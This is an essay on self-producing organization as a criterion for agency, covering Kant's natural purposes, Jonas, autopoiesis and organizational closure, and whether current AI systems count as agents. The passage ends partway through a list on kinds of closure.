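# Self-producing organization as a criterion for agency: autopoiesis, biological autonomy and artificial systems

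## When does a system act on its own behalf?

An agent is something that acts, rather than something to which things merely happen. People and, most would agree, dogs are agents, and rocks are not. Opinion is divided on single cells, robots and computer programs. One tradition in theoretical biology and philosophy, whose picture of the organism goes back to Immanuel Kant, holds that a system is an agent only if it produces and maintains itself. A bacterium builds its own parts out of what it takes in, and it would fall apart if it stopped. Writers in this tradition argue that this is why things can go well or badly for the bacterium itself, and why it can act "on its own behalf", in the biologist Stuart Kauffman's phrase. A chess program does not produce or maintain itself, so by this criterion it is not an agent, however well it plays.

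Philosophers have more often started with human beings who form intentions and carry them out. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. The biological tradition has the reverse difficulty, since it starts with a detailed account of the cell and has to extend it to people and machines.

Engineers and theorists of biological autonomy use the word "autonomous" for different properties. To an engineer, a machine is autonomous to the extent that it works without human help, like a self-driving car or a warehouse robot that plans its own route. Definitions of "agent" in artificial intelligence rest on much the same idea. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) collects a number of them, including one from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, in which an agent is anything that can be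 viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. The paper argues that most such definitions rely on words like "goal", "action" and "perception" without explaining what would make a goal the system's own. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) notes that some formal criteria are so broad that a thermostat counts as an agent, and perhaps a soap bubble too.

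In the other sense, called organizational autonomy here, a system is autonomous if its parts and processes produce and maintain one another, and so maintain the system. A system can be autonomous in either sense without being autonomous in the other. A self-driving car might run for a year without anyone touching the wheel, but a factory made it and a garage replaces its brakes. A newborn kitten can do almost nothing without its mother, yet its body makes and repairs itself. Gardner and Baulin suggest separate words: "agentic" for AI systems that give an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, and "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves. They say that, at present, arguably only organisms are agential.

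Three groups have done most of the work on organizational autonomy. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, biologists in Santiago de Chile, gave the idea an influential formulation in the early 1970s and coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what a living cell does. The enactivists, beginning with a 1991 book by Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, extended the idea from life to mind. Ezequiel Di Paolo is a leading enactivist, and Stapleton and Froese (2015) count artificial life and robotics among the fields in which enactivism guides research. The organizational approach, due mainly to Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and their colleagues, is centred in the Basque Country and Paris and has concentrated on biology, especially on what it means for an organ to have a function.

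The groups overlap (Xabier Barandiaran, who works in San Sebastián, wrote *Defining Agency* with Di Paolo), and they describe their differences differently. In *Biological Organization* (2024), Bich says that enactivists assume that organisms have purposes and use this to explain behaviour, whereas his own organizational school tries to explain the purposes. Enactivists might not accept this description of their view.

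### A thermostat, a candle flame and a bacterium

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the value on its dial, and switches a heater on or off. With the dial at 20 degrees, the heater starts when the room cools to 19 and stops when it warms to 21, so the temperature stays near 20 through most changes in the weather. This is negative feedback, in which a system's output returns as an input and changes the system's activity to reduce the output's deviation from some value.

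*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) bases its account of purpose on this mechanism. The short essay helped to found cybernetics, the general study of control in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as activity that narrows the gap between the present state and a target.

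Organisms have many such loops. The physiologist Walter Cannon had already coined the term homeostasis for the body's capacity to keep quantities like temperature and acidity within a narrow range, largely by negative feedback. Bich describes a loop at the scale of molecules. A chain of reactions in a cell turns substance A into B and, after further steps, into an end product N. The enzyme that speeds up the first reaction has a second binding site, separate from its catalytic site. When N accumulates, molecules of N attach there, the enzyme changes shape and stops working, and production of N falls. This loop has the same circuit diagram as a thermostat. Cyberneticians valued such matches because they could then transfer models between machines and cells.

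The circuit diagram does not show where the target comes from. The user sets it. If the user turns the dial to 30, the thermostat will heat the room to 30, and nothing about the device makes this a mistake. Its goal is extrinsic, meaning that it is a goal for the person who designed or uses the device. The thermostat also does not depend on the temperature it controls. If someone disconnected it and left it in a drawer for ten years, it would very likely still work. Bich objects that the 1943 account equates a purpose with the end state on which a mechanism converges, so it cannot distinguish a mechanism that a system builds and uses itself from one that somebody else builds and uses.

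A candle flame exists only while its combustion reactions continue. As Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) describe, the heat of those reactions keeps the temperature above the point at which combustion occurs, turns wax to vapour, and sets up air currents that draw in oxygen and carry away the products of burning. The reactions depend on all of these effects, so the flame helps to maintain the conditions for its own activity. This is the basic meaning of self-maintenance.

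Physicists class the flame among far-from-equilibrium systems. At thermodynamic equilibrium, differences in temperature and concentration have evened out and nothing drives further change. A flame persists only by staying away from that state, with fuel and oxygen going in and heat and waste going out. Similarly, when a thin layer of liquid is heated from below past a certain temperature, the random motion of its molecules gives way to a honeycomb of rotating cells, which disappears when the heating stops. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, contrasts these "dissipative" structures with "conservative" ones such as rocks and crystals, which are held together by forces between their parts and last without doing anything until something breaks them. The thermostat's casing and wiring are conservative structures.

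Mossio and colleagues argue that because the flame exists only as long as it burns in a certain way, there is something it "must" do. Its own conditions of existence set the standard for success or failure, so no designer has to choose that standard, and it would hold even if nobody wanted the light. A standard that arises this way is an intrinsic norm, and the flame is the simplest case. But a flame that goes out may not have failed at anything; it may just have ended. The step from "it would otherwise cease to exist" to "it ought to do this" is therefore one point at which critics can reject the argument, and those who find no norm in the flame will ask what the bacterium has that the flame lacks.

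Agency requires regulation as well as self-maintenance. Barandiaran's example of a system without regulation is a tornado, which disappears when the temperature and pressure of the air change and can do nothing to prevent this. A candle flame likewise does not burn more slowly to save wax. So nobody in the tradition regards the flame as a full agent, although it maintains itself.

A bacterium also lasts only while matter and energy flow through it, but it makes the equipment that keeps the flow going. Its proteins are short-lived. They lose their working shape when temperature or acidity shifts, and the cell breaks down the ones that no longer work and builds new ones from the pieces. The enzymes that do this are also proteins that the cell has to replace. The same chemistry produces the membrane, which holds the cell together and controls what passes in and out. Hardly any of this activity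 can pause. Bich mentions bacterial spores as an extreme exception, and even they shut down only partly.

Theorists call a process precarious if it runs down when removed from the network that supports it. A flame is precarious in a simple way, because everything in it contributes to one undivided pattern, whereas a cell contains many different processes that sustain one another.

The cell also pumps ions across its membrane to hold internal concentrations steady, and many bacteria swim towards richer food. This is feedback with a target as definite as a thermostat's 20 degrees, but nobody sets the target. It is the range of conditions within which the cell can go on existing, which the literature calls its viability. On this view, as Barandiaran and colleagues put it, whatever an organism is doing, there is something it ought to be doing, for itself and not for an observer. They quote the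 philosopher Hans Jonas on metabolism: "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

### The argument in steps

Applied to artificial systems, this line of thought yields a short argument.

1. An agent acts on goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if something is at stake for that system.
3. Something is at stake for a system only if its existence depends on its own activity.
4. The existence of current AI systems does not depend on their own activity.
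5. So current AI systems are not agents.

The argument is valid. Steps 1 to 3 link a series of necessary conditions and step 4 denies the last of them, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the four premises. But the argument does not imply that everything that maintains itself is an agent, and the flame shows why it would be a mistake to say so.

Few people dispute step 1. Barandiaran and colleagues support it with the example of a person with Parkinson's disease who has a tremor. The movement starts in her own body, but we do not call it her action, because no goal or norm of hers guides it.

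Step 2 is harder. Suppose a thermostat's maker has permanently fixed its target at 20 degrees. The target is now inside the device and governs everything it does, but it is disputed whether that makes it the device's *own* goal. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an observer's judgement of how well a system is doing is not enough, so the standard has to come from the nature of the system itself. Someone who thinks "own" means only "internal and in control of behaviour" will find this demand unnecessary.

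The argument depends mostly on step 3, which can be read loosely or strictly. A company may withdraw a product that performs badly, so in a loose sense the product's existence depends on what it does. Bich grants something similar, that a tool's goal has to do with its existence because people make it for that use. But the tool's goal is not to maintain itself. The tradition needs the stricter reading, on which the system's own activity must bring about some of the conditions the system depends on, as the heat of the flame melts the wax.

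Another objection is that people care about many things that do nothing for their survival, and some die for them. Barandiaran and colleagues can accommodate this, because on their account the thing that persists need not be a metabolism. A network of habits or social practices could also sustain itself and set its own norms. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore treat life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, unlike Moreno and others, who tie autonomy to metabolism. On this wider view, not being alive is no longer enough to exclude machines.

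Step 4 is a claim about the systems people have built so far. Barandiaran observes that robots can channel energy to change their surroundings but depend on humans for their design and continued existence. A language model's stored parameters, like the thermostat in its drawer, stay the same whether or not anyone runs the model.

Opponents reject different steps of the argument. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by its role and not its material, reject step 2. In their view, an internal state that steers a system's behaviour as goals do is that system's goal, whether or not anything is at stake. Gradualists reject the sharp "only if" in step 3 because a system's existence can depend on its activity to varying degrees, and they would expect stakes and agency to vary with that dependence. Software optimists can grant the first three steps but deny that step 4 holds of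 programs as such, since they think processes in a computer could sustain one another much as the reactions in a cell do.

Eliminativists accept the conclusion, but their reason does not help the tradition, because it also implies that bacteria and humans are not agents. They regard agency as a convenient shorthand for physical interactions too complicated to follow in detail. Barandiaran replies that they would still have to explain why the shorthand works so well for some systems and so poorly for others.

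## Kant's natural purposes and self-legislation, from 1790

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790; *Critique of the Power of Judgment* in newer translations), Kant took up the old question of why talk of purposes suits some things much better than others. He answered it by describing organisms as beings that produce themselves. Five years earlier he had published a theory of autonomy, in which a will gives itself its own law. He devised that theory to explain how morality can bind us, and it does not deal with trees or cells. Later writers have tried to join the two ideas, which would mean that a self-producing cell already has a little of what makes a person free.

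### Cause and effect of itself

Kant asks whether anything in nature is a purpose considered on its own, apart from its use to something else. He does not think usefulness is enough to show this. Rivers leave fertile mud on their banks, and snow shields crops from frost and lets people travel by sleigh, but it does not follow that nature put mud and snow there for us. Reindeer are a great help to people in the far north, but only because people live there, and Kant sees no reason why people must live there.

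Kant says that we regard a thing as a purpose when we cannot make sense of its form without supposing that a concept of the thing guided its production. For example, someone who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand in an apparently uninhabited country will conclude that a person drew it, because wind, waves or animals are so unlikely to have done so. The form of an organism also seems to go beyond what ordinary natural laws would lead us to expect, but an organism is a product of nature rather than art. So Kant has to explain how something could be both a purpose and a product of nature. His provisional answer is that such a thing, a "natural purpose", is "both cause and effect of itself".

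He illustrates this with a tree. A tree generates another tree of the same kind, so the kind continually produces itself. The individual tree also produces itself by growing, because it converts what it takes in into its own sort of material before building with it. Its parts also keep one another going. The tree produces its leaves, but it dies if they are repeatedly stripped off. When a tree loses a part that neighbouring parts need, the remaining parts may make up for the loss.

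In a watch, one wheel moves another, and each is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel made any other. A watch does not produce other watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself when it goes wrong. The cause of its parts lies outside it, in a person who had an idea of the whole watch before making any of them.

Kant admits that "cause and effect of itself" is "somewhat inexact", and he replaces it with two conditions. First, the parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch meets this condition, since its wheels would not be made except for a watch. Second, the parts must produce one another's form, and so produce the whole by their own causality, which the parts of a watch do not do. Everything in a being that meets both conditions is both an end and a means. Neither condition requires reproduction, so a sterile mule can be a natural purpose even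 though, unlike the tree in Kant's example, it cannot reproduce.

Kant calls a natural purpose an "organised and self-organising" being. Weber and Varela (2002) say in *Life after Kant* that this anticipates almost literally the definition of autopoiesis that Maturana and Varela gave in the 1970s. The two accounts describe the relations between parts in closely similar ways, but they differ on what we may conclude when we find such relations in nature.

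### Why Kant allowed the judgement but not the explanation

Causes and effects ordinarily form a series that runs one way. If A brings about B, then B cannot also have brought about A. Kant recognizes one familiar exception, which is intention. A house is the cause of the rent that its owner collects, but the thought of the rent caused the owner to build the house. The effect can also be a cause here because it existed beforehand as an idea in somebody's mind.

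A tree has no builder who could have had an idea of the whole tree in advance. Kant therefore treats that idea as a "ground of cognition" for whoever is studying the tree. We use it to understand how the parts belong together, without claiming that it made them. In his terms, the concept of a natural purpose is regulative (a guide for inquiry) rather than constitutive (a claim about what the object is).

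Kant also distinguishes two kinds of judgement. In a determining judgement, we place a case under a law we already have, while in a reflecting judgement, we look for a principle where we have no adequate law. Moss (2024), in *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency*, gives the example of something falling off a desk, which we put down to gravity. If it instead takes off and heads for the window, the laws we would normally apply seem to fail, and we judge that it is acting for a purpose of its own.

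Kant could therefore keep two maxims that look contradictory. One is to judge all production of material things by merely mechanical laws, and the other is that some products of nature require us to think of final causes. These would conflict as assertions about how organisms come about, but not as instructions for inquiry. In the book's *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, he says that our permission to seek mechanical explanations is "entirely unrestricted". He doubts only that human beings could ever complete one for an organism, and he denies that a Newton will ever explain even a blade of grass in this way.

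Kant says we cannot prove that mechanism is insufficient, because we do not see into the "first inner ground" of nature's laws. But he finds the alternatives no better. The claim that matter itself is alive contradicts his concept of matter as inert, and it is circular, since we meet living matter only in organisms. He also thinks we have no means of establishing that God designed organisms.

Biologists can now trace in detail how proteins, membranes and genes contribute to one another's production, which Kant could not do. This weakens his case considerably, because each step is ordinary chemistry, but it does not refute him. He could reply that the chemist describes many reactions and that we are still the ones who single out some of them as *for* the cell. Anyone who claims that purposes are real features of organisms has to show that the cell itself does this singling out.

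### A will that gives itself its law

Kant set out his account of autonomy in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The word combines the Greek words for "self" and "law". A will is autonomous if the law that binds it comes from the will itself and not from something it happens to want. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep his customers follows a rule that binds him only as long as he wants customers. Kant calls this heteronomy, or taking one's law from elsewhere.

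Kant's test for a law of one's own is whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle. A man who needs money might consider borrowing it with a promise to repay, although he knows he never can. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own would get him nothing. So he cannot want the principle to be a universal law and also benefit from it. He reaches the moral law by his own reasoning and binds himself by it, but he cannot invent it as he pleases, because any rational being who reasons correctly would reach the same result.

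This test does not refer to survival. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines a prince who threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not be sure he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, because he knows he ought to. In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that if nature's purpose for us were only our preservation and welfare, instinct would have served it better than reason.

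In the *Critique of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, the half of the 1790 book that deals with organisms, Kant connects nature with freedom in a limited way. He argues that nature can prepare human beings to set ends for themselves. It gives us drives to guide us, and culture frees us enough to tighten or loosen them as reason requires. But Kant holds that nature cannot produce morality. He finds "unconditional legislation with regard to ends" only in human beings, and only as subjects of morality.

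Neither the tree nor the man in need of money takes its standard from outside. No designer decided that the tree needs leaves, and no king has to forbid the false promise. But the tree needs leaves because of how it stays alive. It has not adopted this requirement, does not recognise it and cannot refuse it. If caterpillars strip its branches, the tree does badly but has broken no rule. The man who makes a false promise knows the rule he is breaking and could have kept it, so we can hold him to account.

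### Jonas on metabolism and freedom

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Martin Heidegger, tried to find freedom in even the simplest forms of life. He began while serving as a soldier in the Second World War, and in the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas* (1944), written to his wife, he describes life as "an organizing form which has itself for a goal". *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) develops this idea into what he called needful freedom.

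A stone remains the same stone by keeping its matter, but an organism has to keep replacing its matter, so its identity lies in its form. For Jonas, an organism is free in that no particular portion of matter is essential to it, and needy in that it dies if it stops taking in new matter. He infers that an organism's existence is a continual concern to it, and that even the simplest one therefore has an inner perspective. Because we are alive ourselves, we know what it is to want to go on, and Jonas thought this lets us recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical.

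A candle flame, like an organism, keeps its form while its matter changes, so Jonas must add that an organism makes the parts that maintain its form. He weakened his position in a short appendix by exempting DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals from metabolism. Dheur and Saupe, in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, reject the exemption and argue that dropping it fits his general view better.

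In another wartime letter, quoted in *Hans Jonas' Philosophy of the Organism*, Jonas says he uses "freedom" in a "descriptive sense". That seems right, and it limits what he can infer from this freedom. A form's freedom from any particular matter is a fact about how organisms persist, and it involves no choice. According to EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas*, Jonas places metabolism and human thought in a single ascending series, with movement, appetite, feeling and perception in between. But this does not show that the same thing increases throughout the series.

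### Weber and Varela's step beyond Kant

Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela thought that Jonas had lacked only a scientific theory of self-production, and that autopoiesis supplied it. Kant had allowed us to view organisms as purposive, but Weber and Varela claim that organisms really are. They find two kinds of purpose in even the simplest cell. It maintains its own identity, and by doing so it gives its surroundings meaning. Sucrose, for example, becomes food when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to sustain itself. They conclude that the "Newton of the grassblade" was the meeting of this biology with Jonas's philosophy, rather than one person.

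The claim about sucrose is persuasive, because whether a molecule nourishes a bacterium depends on the bacterium's metabolism and not on an observer's decision. Weber and Varela go much further when they write that an individual that produces itself is "ipso facto a locus of sensation and agency". Nothing in the biology of self-production shows that such an individual has sensation. They base that claim on Jonas's appeal to our experience of being alive, and Kant could answer that extending this experience to bacteria is what he meant by a reflecting judgement.

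Autopoiesis may also be too broad to explain why organisms have purposes. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, objects that non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up that same reaction, already have the defining features of autopoiesis. If so, either some chemical mixtures have purposes or organisms do not get theirs from self-production. A defender can answer that autocatalysis alone does not create a boundary, but would then have to explain why a boundary should give something purposes.

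Weber and Varela borrow from Jonas the idea that life says "Yes!" to itself. But a bacterium cannot decide against its own continued life. The man in Kant's example, whom a prince threatens with death, can weigh his life against something else and choose to give it up. This ability is a large part of what Kant meant by giving oneself a law.

### Korsgaard and the Hegelian reading

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian moral philosopher, connects the two ideas by starting from human action. She holds that a person makes herself into an agent by acting. This sounds paradoxical, since the person would apparently have to exist already to do the making. Korsgaard replies that living things make themselves all the time. On her account, to be a giraffe is to continually make oneself into a giraffe, through activities such as eating and digesting.

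In a person's case the material is her impulses. If she acts on whichever impulse is strongest, with no principle that would apply on any other occasion, there is no difference between her acting and the impulse operating in her. A principle that covers other cases unifies her into someone who can be the author of what she does, and Korsgaard argues that Kant's moral law is the principle that fully achieves this. Other animals' instincts are also laws of their own, but because we are aware of our impulses, we can ask whether to act on them, and so we have to find principles for ourselves.

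This is probably the best argument for a real kinship between the two kinds of autonomy, since it explains why both involve a standard that nobody imposes from outside. A giraffe that stops digesting is failing at being a giraffe, and a person who follows no principle is failing at being an agent. Still, metabolism makes a body and deliberation makes a unified point of view, and one can succeed while the other fails. A liar can be perfectly healthy, and the man who refuses the prince preserves his unity as an agent through an act that leads to his death. It is hard to see how one activity could be a more developed version of the other if succeeding at one can mean giving up the other.

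G. W. F. Hegel, a generation after Kant, held that organisms have norms of their own. Corti (2022), in *The ‘Is’ and the ‘Ought’ of the Animal Organism*, finds these norms in Hegel's philosophy of nature, whereas other readers have often located norms only in social and spiritual life. In lectures of 1828 Hegel said that every organ secretes something that other organs feed on, so that each is both a means and an end. On Corti's reading, the standard for an animal comes from this organization, and the standard of its species is derivative.

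Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, gives an example that illustrates the difference, although she uses it for another purpose. A hypothetical goat is born with two legs but is able to live. It is defective by the norm for goats, but if the standard is only that its organs sustain one another, it may be doing well enough. Corti's reading thus gives the individual animal a norm of its own, but it conflicts with some ordinary judgements about defects. The reading supports the view that there are norms in nature before anyone reasons about them, but the goat, like Kant's tree, does not give itself its norm.

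### Teufel's objection

All these attempts assume that a whole organism can in some sense produce its own parts. Teufel (2011), in *Wholes that cause their parts*, argues that no version of this idea can satisfy everything that believers in real biological purposes ask of it. Cuciniello reconstructs his reasoning. He takes two principles about composition from the mechanistic picture of nature: a whole remains the same only while it has the same parts, and at any one moment the parts can determine the whole, because they make it up, but not the other way round. He then requires three things of a self-producing whole:

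1. As a cause, it must exist before the parts that it produces.
2. The whole that does the producing and the whole that results must be the same, or nothing has produced *itself*.
3. It must not be the cause of its own causes.

A bacterium might build a new enzyme between noon and ten past. If the bacterium at noon is strictly the same whole as the later one, then the enzyme is part of the thing that made it, and the bacterium is both cause and effect of the enzyme. If they are different wholes, because only the later one contains the enzyme, then an earlier thing has caused part of a later thing. That is ordinary mechanism, and nothing has produced itself. Someone could instead say that the producer is the bacterium's form, or something else other than the sum of its molecules. But Kant's definition is about a whole made up of parts, and this producer would not be one.

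A defender should first reject the principle that a whole lasts only as long as its exact parts do. By that standard a dog that sheds a hair becomes a different dog, so the principle would rule out nearly every lasting thing, not only natural purposes. More plausibly, the bacterium consists at each moment of the molecules it has then, and remains the same bacterium because its organization continues. Jonas's account of form and matter is much the same. According to Cuciniello, Teufel calls revisions of this kind "non-starters". That seems too hasty, because we easily recognize rivers and football clubs as the same after their parts change.

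But the defender cannot choose a standard of sameness for convenience. If biologists decide which changes count as survival, the observer supplies the unity, and Kant was right. Precariousness offers a better standard, because a cell's processes depend on one another whatever anyone decides. It helps less when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, because the organization itself changes.

If an organism can stay the same while its molecules change, the causal circle is much less puzzling. A woman who teaches herself Italian causes her own knowledge without causing her own causes. "Herself" refers to the person who persists, while her earlier states cause her later ones. Similarly, a tree's leaves this year feed the growth that produces next year's leaves. Teufel objects that causation of this sort "walks and quacks like good old mechanism". A naturalist can accept this, since the aim was compatibility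 with mechanism. But a causal circle then no longer establishes a purpose by itself, and the naturalist needs a further account of why the parts are *for* the whole. The organizational approach bases its account on closure of constraints, in which constraints such as enzymes and membranes each depend on others in the same system.

Others defend the influence of wholes on parts more directly. Krickel, in *Making Sense of Interlevel Causation in Mechanisms from a Metaphysical Perspective*, sets out an argument close to Teufel's second principle, on which wholes and their parts can never be cause and effect. Amin, in *The Philosopher’s Error*, replies that making up a whole is only one of the relations involved, and that a whole can also constrain what its parts do. It is difficult to find a case where the whole does this, and not just one of its parts. According to Cuciniello, DiFrisco and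 Gawne hold that specific parts, such as the neurons behind a daily rhythm, are always in control, although they concede that the organizational approach may be a defensible form of holism.

Teufel's argument shows that nothing is literally the cause of itself if we demand strict identity of parts. This is less damaging than it looks, since Kant himself called the phrase "cause of itself" inexact. It remains open whether a process that continues itself by ordinary causes thereby has a purpose.

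### Precondition, lesser form or analogy?

Human beings are the clearest case we have of self-legislation, and human deliberation stops when metabolism does. Self-production is therefore a precondition of our self-legislation in fact, but it is not part of Kant's concept. He meant the moral law to hold for all rational beings, including God, who has no body to maintain. To make self-production a precondition in principle, one would have to show that a norm can bind only a being whose own existence is at stake. Kant's example of a man whose prince threatens to execute him unless he gives false testimony makes this look doubtful. Only a mortal being can risk its life, but the man's mortality explains what he risks by refusing, not why he ought to refuse.

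Calling self-production a lesser form of self-legislation implies that a being that produces itself more thoroughly is closer to giving itself laws. An oak makes itself at least as thoroughly as a human being does, and makes its own food as well, but that brings it no closer to considering a rule and rejecting it. That ability probably depends on something else, perhaps a nervous system and language, or growing up among people who ask for reasons.

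The autonomy of a cell and the autonomy of a person are best described as analogous. The analogy is informative because in both cases the standard belongs to the activity it governs, so we can ask how well the cell or the person is doing without first asking what somebody else wants from it. Kant himself drew the analogy from humans to organisms, saying that we investigate organisms "by a distant analogy with our own causality according to purposes". If he was right, it would be circular to explain human autonomy by the autonomy of cells.

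None of this refutes the claim that an agent must produce and maintain itself. Dogs do not legislate for themselves in Kant's sense, yet hardly anyone denies that they act. But supporters of the claim have to defend it on biological grounds, because Kant's moral philosophy does not support it.

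## Autopoiesis and organizational closure in the 1970s

In Chile in the early 1970s, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that we can make sense of organisms without treating them as purposes, which Kant had thought impossible. They kept something close to Kant's picture of parts that produce one another, but offered it as a description of how cells work, and held that talk of purposes adds nothing to that description.

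### The trouble with lists

Maturana began teaching biology to medical students in Santiago in 1960. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) contains their essay on autopoiesis, which had appeared in Spanish in 1972, and an introduction by Maturana. In it he recalls that his students always asked what began when living things began and has stayed the same ever since. He could list features like growth, heredity, reproduction and responsiveness to stimuli. But to know when the list was complete, he needed to know already what a living system was, which was the question he was using the list to answer.

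Beer points out in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that scientists also commonly describe a living system as just its molecules and their reactions. Maturana and Varela assumed instead that all living systems share one organization, whatever they consist of. This seems a reasonable starting point, since thoroughly mixing all the molecules of a bacterium in a jar would not make a bacterium.

Maturana and Varela argue that reproduction cannot be what makes something alive, because a living thing must exist before it can reproduce. The same applies to evolution, which depends on reproduction. A nerve cell that will never divide again supports their argument, because it is clearly alive.

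Maturana had been calling the organization he was looking for "circular", and he disliked the word. Then a friend told him about an essay on Don Quixote's choice between the path of arms (*praxis*, or action) and the path of letters (*poiesis*, or production). He added the Greek for "self" to *poiesis* and got "autopoiesis".

### The definition and the cell

Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic *machine*. By "machine" they mean any physical system, not just an artefact, that we explain by the relations between its parts rather than by what the parts are made of. Their definition has three clauses.

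1. The system is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. In a cell, chemical reactions build proteins, fats and nucleic acids and break them down again.
2. The components, by interacting, continually regenerate the network that produced them. DNA helps to specify the cell's proteins, and some of those proteins copy the DNA or build more proteins, while small molecules speed up or slow down the reactions. If the reactions stopped, nothing would replace the enzymes, and without enzymes the reactions could not start again.
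3. The components also make the system a distinct unit in the space they occupy, by fixing where the network is. The cell's membrane does much of this work. The network produces the membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules of the network close enough together to react.

The third clause excludes autocatalysis, because an autocatalytic reaction in a test tube is bounded by glass that it did not make. Maturana and Varela would give this answer to García-Valdecasas's objection that non-living processes already have the defining features of autopoiesis. They included the boundary to make the system an individual, and in 1972 they were not trying to derive purposes from it.

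An allopoietic machine produces something other than itself. A car factory, for example, produces cars, while other firms make its robots and walls. A factory that made all its own robots and walls from raw materials, and kept going only because it did so, would be autopoietic. Maturana and Varela would have to call it alive, because they claim that any autopoietic system in physical space is living. They don't seem to mind this. They attribute resistance to the idea of a man-made living thing to a fear of losing our awe of life, which they call nonsense.

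A cell's own operation determines where it ends, so Maturana and Varela say it has an individuality that does not depend on an observer. The later literature calls this self-individuation. The boundary of a factory, in contrast, depends on someone deciding, for instance, whether it includes the warehouse across the road.

Maturana and Varela also say that an autopoietic machine has no inputs or outputs. Sugar enters a bacterium and waste leaves it, but they argue that the sugar only disturbs the cell, and the cell's own make-up determines what happens next. We can still describe a living thing in terms of inputs and outputs when it is part of something larger. A brewer can correctly treat yeast as a device for turning sugar into alcohol, but that description leaves out how the yeast makes itself.

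The definition does not mention energy. Maturana and Varela assume that the components satisfy the laws of thermodynamics, and they treat the energy supply as part of how a particular cell realizes its organization. This made the definition abstract enough for them to model on a computer in 1974, but it left out the flow of matter and energy that makes a living system precarious.

### Organization, structure and structural coupling

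A system's organization is the set of relations that make it the kind of system it is. Its structure consists of its actual components and all the relations between them at a given time. A bacterium that replaces many of its proteins changes its structure but keeps its organization. If it loses its organization, it is dead, even if most of its molecules remain. Maturana admits that the 1972 essay does not keep the two terms strictly apart, and Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, note that the terminology of another article from that year was not yet settled.

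The same organization can be realized by many structures. All known life uses nucleic acids and proteins, but for Maturana and Varela this does not show that life requires them.

The distinction also helps with the caterpillar, which was a problem for the idea that an organism remains the same as long as its organization does. Maturana and Varela mean autopoietic organization, which the caterpillar and the butterfly share. They say that a living thing keeps its identity for as long as its autopoiesis continues without a break, however much else changes. This accounts for metamorphosis, but when a bacterium divides, autopoiesis continues without a break into both daughter cells. They cannot both be the original individual, so unbroken autopoiesis is not quite enough to preserve identity.

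An organism's structure changes throughout its life, partly in response to its surroundings. When the sugar lactose reaches certain bacteria, they start making the enzymes that digest it, whereas bacteria without the relevant genes do not. The lactose triggers the change, and the cell's structure determines what the change is. The bacteria alter their environment in turn by using up the sugar and releasing acids. Maturana and Varela call the result of such a history of mutual change "structural coupling".

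A shoe and a foot also come to fit each other in this way, and Maturana says that structural coupling is not peculiar to living things. Organisms differ in that their autopoiesis has to stay constant throughout the coupling. On this view, an organism that is still alive has stayed adapted, and it no more needs an internal picture of its environment to do so than the shoe needs a picture of the foot. Observers can see both the organism and its surroundings, so they notice the fit and are tempted to say that the organism represents the world.

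### Varela's generalization

Maturana had reached a similar view of the nervous system through his research on colour vision. Many different mixtures of light look the same colour, so he could not explain the colours people see by mapping the light onto the activity of the nervous system. Instead, he worked with Gabriela Uribe and Samy Frenk to compare the activity of the retina with the colours people report, and in 1968 the three claimed to have accounted for the whole range of colour experience. Maturana concluded that the nervous system determines its own activity and that the outside world only triggers it. This is a bold inference from one set of results, since light clearly has a strong effect on what we see, even if it does not determine it alone.

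Neurons affect one another mainly by changing one another's activity, not by manufacturing one another. So the nervous system looks closed in something like the way a cell is, but it does not fit the definition of autopoiesis. Varela (1979), in *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, solved this by dropping the requirement that the network produce components. A system is organizationally closed, in his sense, if it meets two conditions:

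1. Its processes depend on one another, recursively, for their generation and for their realization as a network.
2. They constitute the system as a unity in whatever domain the processes exist.

Varela claims that every autonomous system is organizationally closed. Autopoiesis is the case of closure in which the processes are chemical reactions that make molecules, and he applies the same analysis to the nervous and immune systems. His essay *The Creative Circle* gives lichen as a simple example of closure between organisms. The algae and fungi in a lichen satisfy each other's needs and together form a new autonomous unit, which disappears if the exchange is interrupted.

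The second condition is much harder to apply outside the cell. A membrane shows where a bacterium ends, but the nervous system, hormones, muscles and sense organs constantly affect one another, and it is not clear that the network itself determines which of them belong to it. If a physiologist has to decide, the system's boundary again depends on an observer. Even so, the wider definition matters a great deal for artificial systems, because a system no longer has to be made of self-producing molecules to count as autonomous.

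The word "closure" has many other uses. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, list several and complain that people also confuse closure with plain feedback. These are the notions a reader is most likely to meet:

- Feedback is not enough for organizational closure, because nothing in a thermostat's loop keeps the switch or the thermometer in existence.
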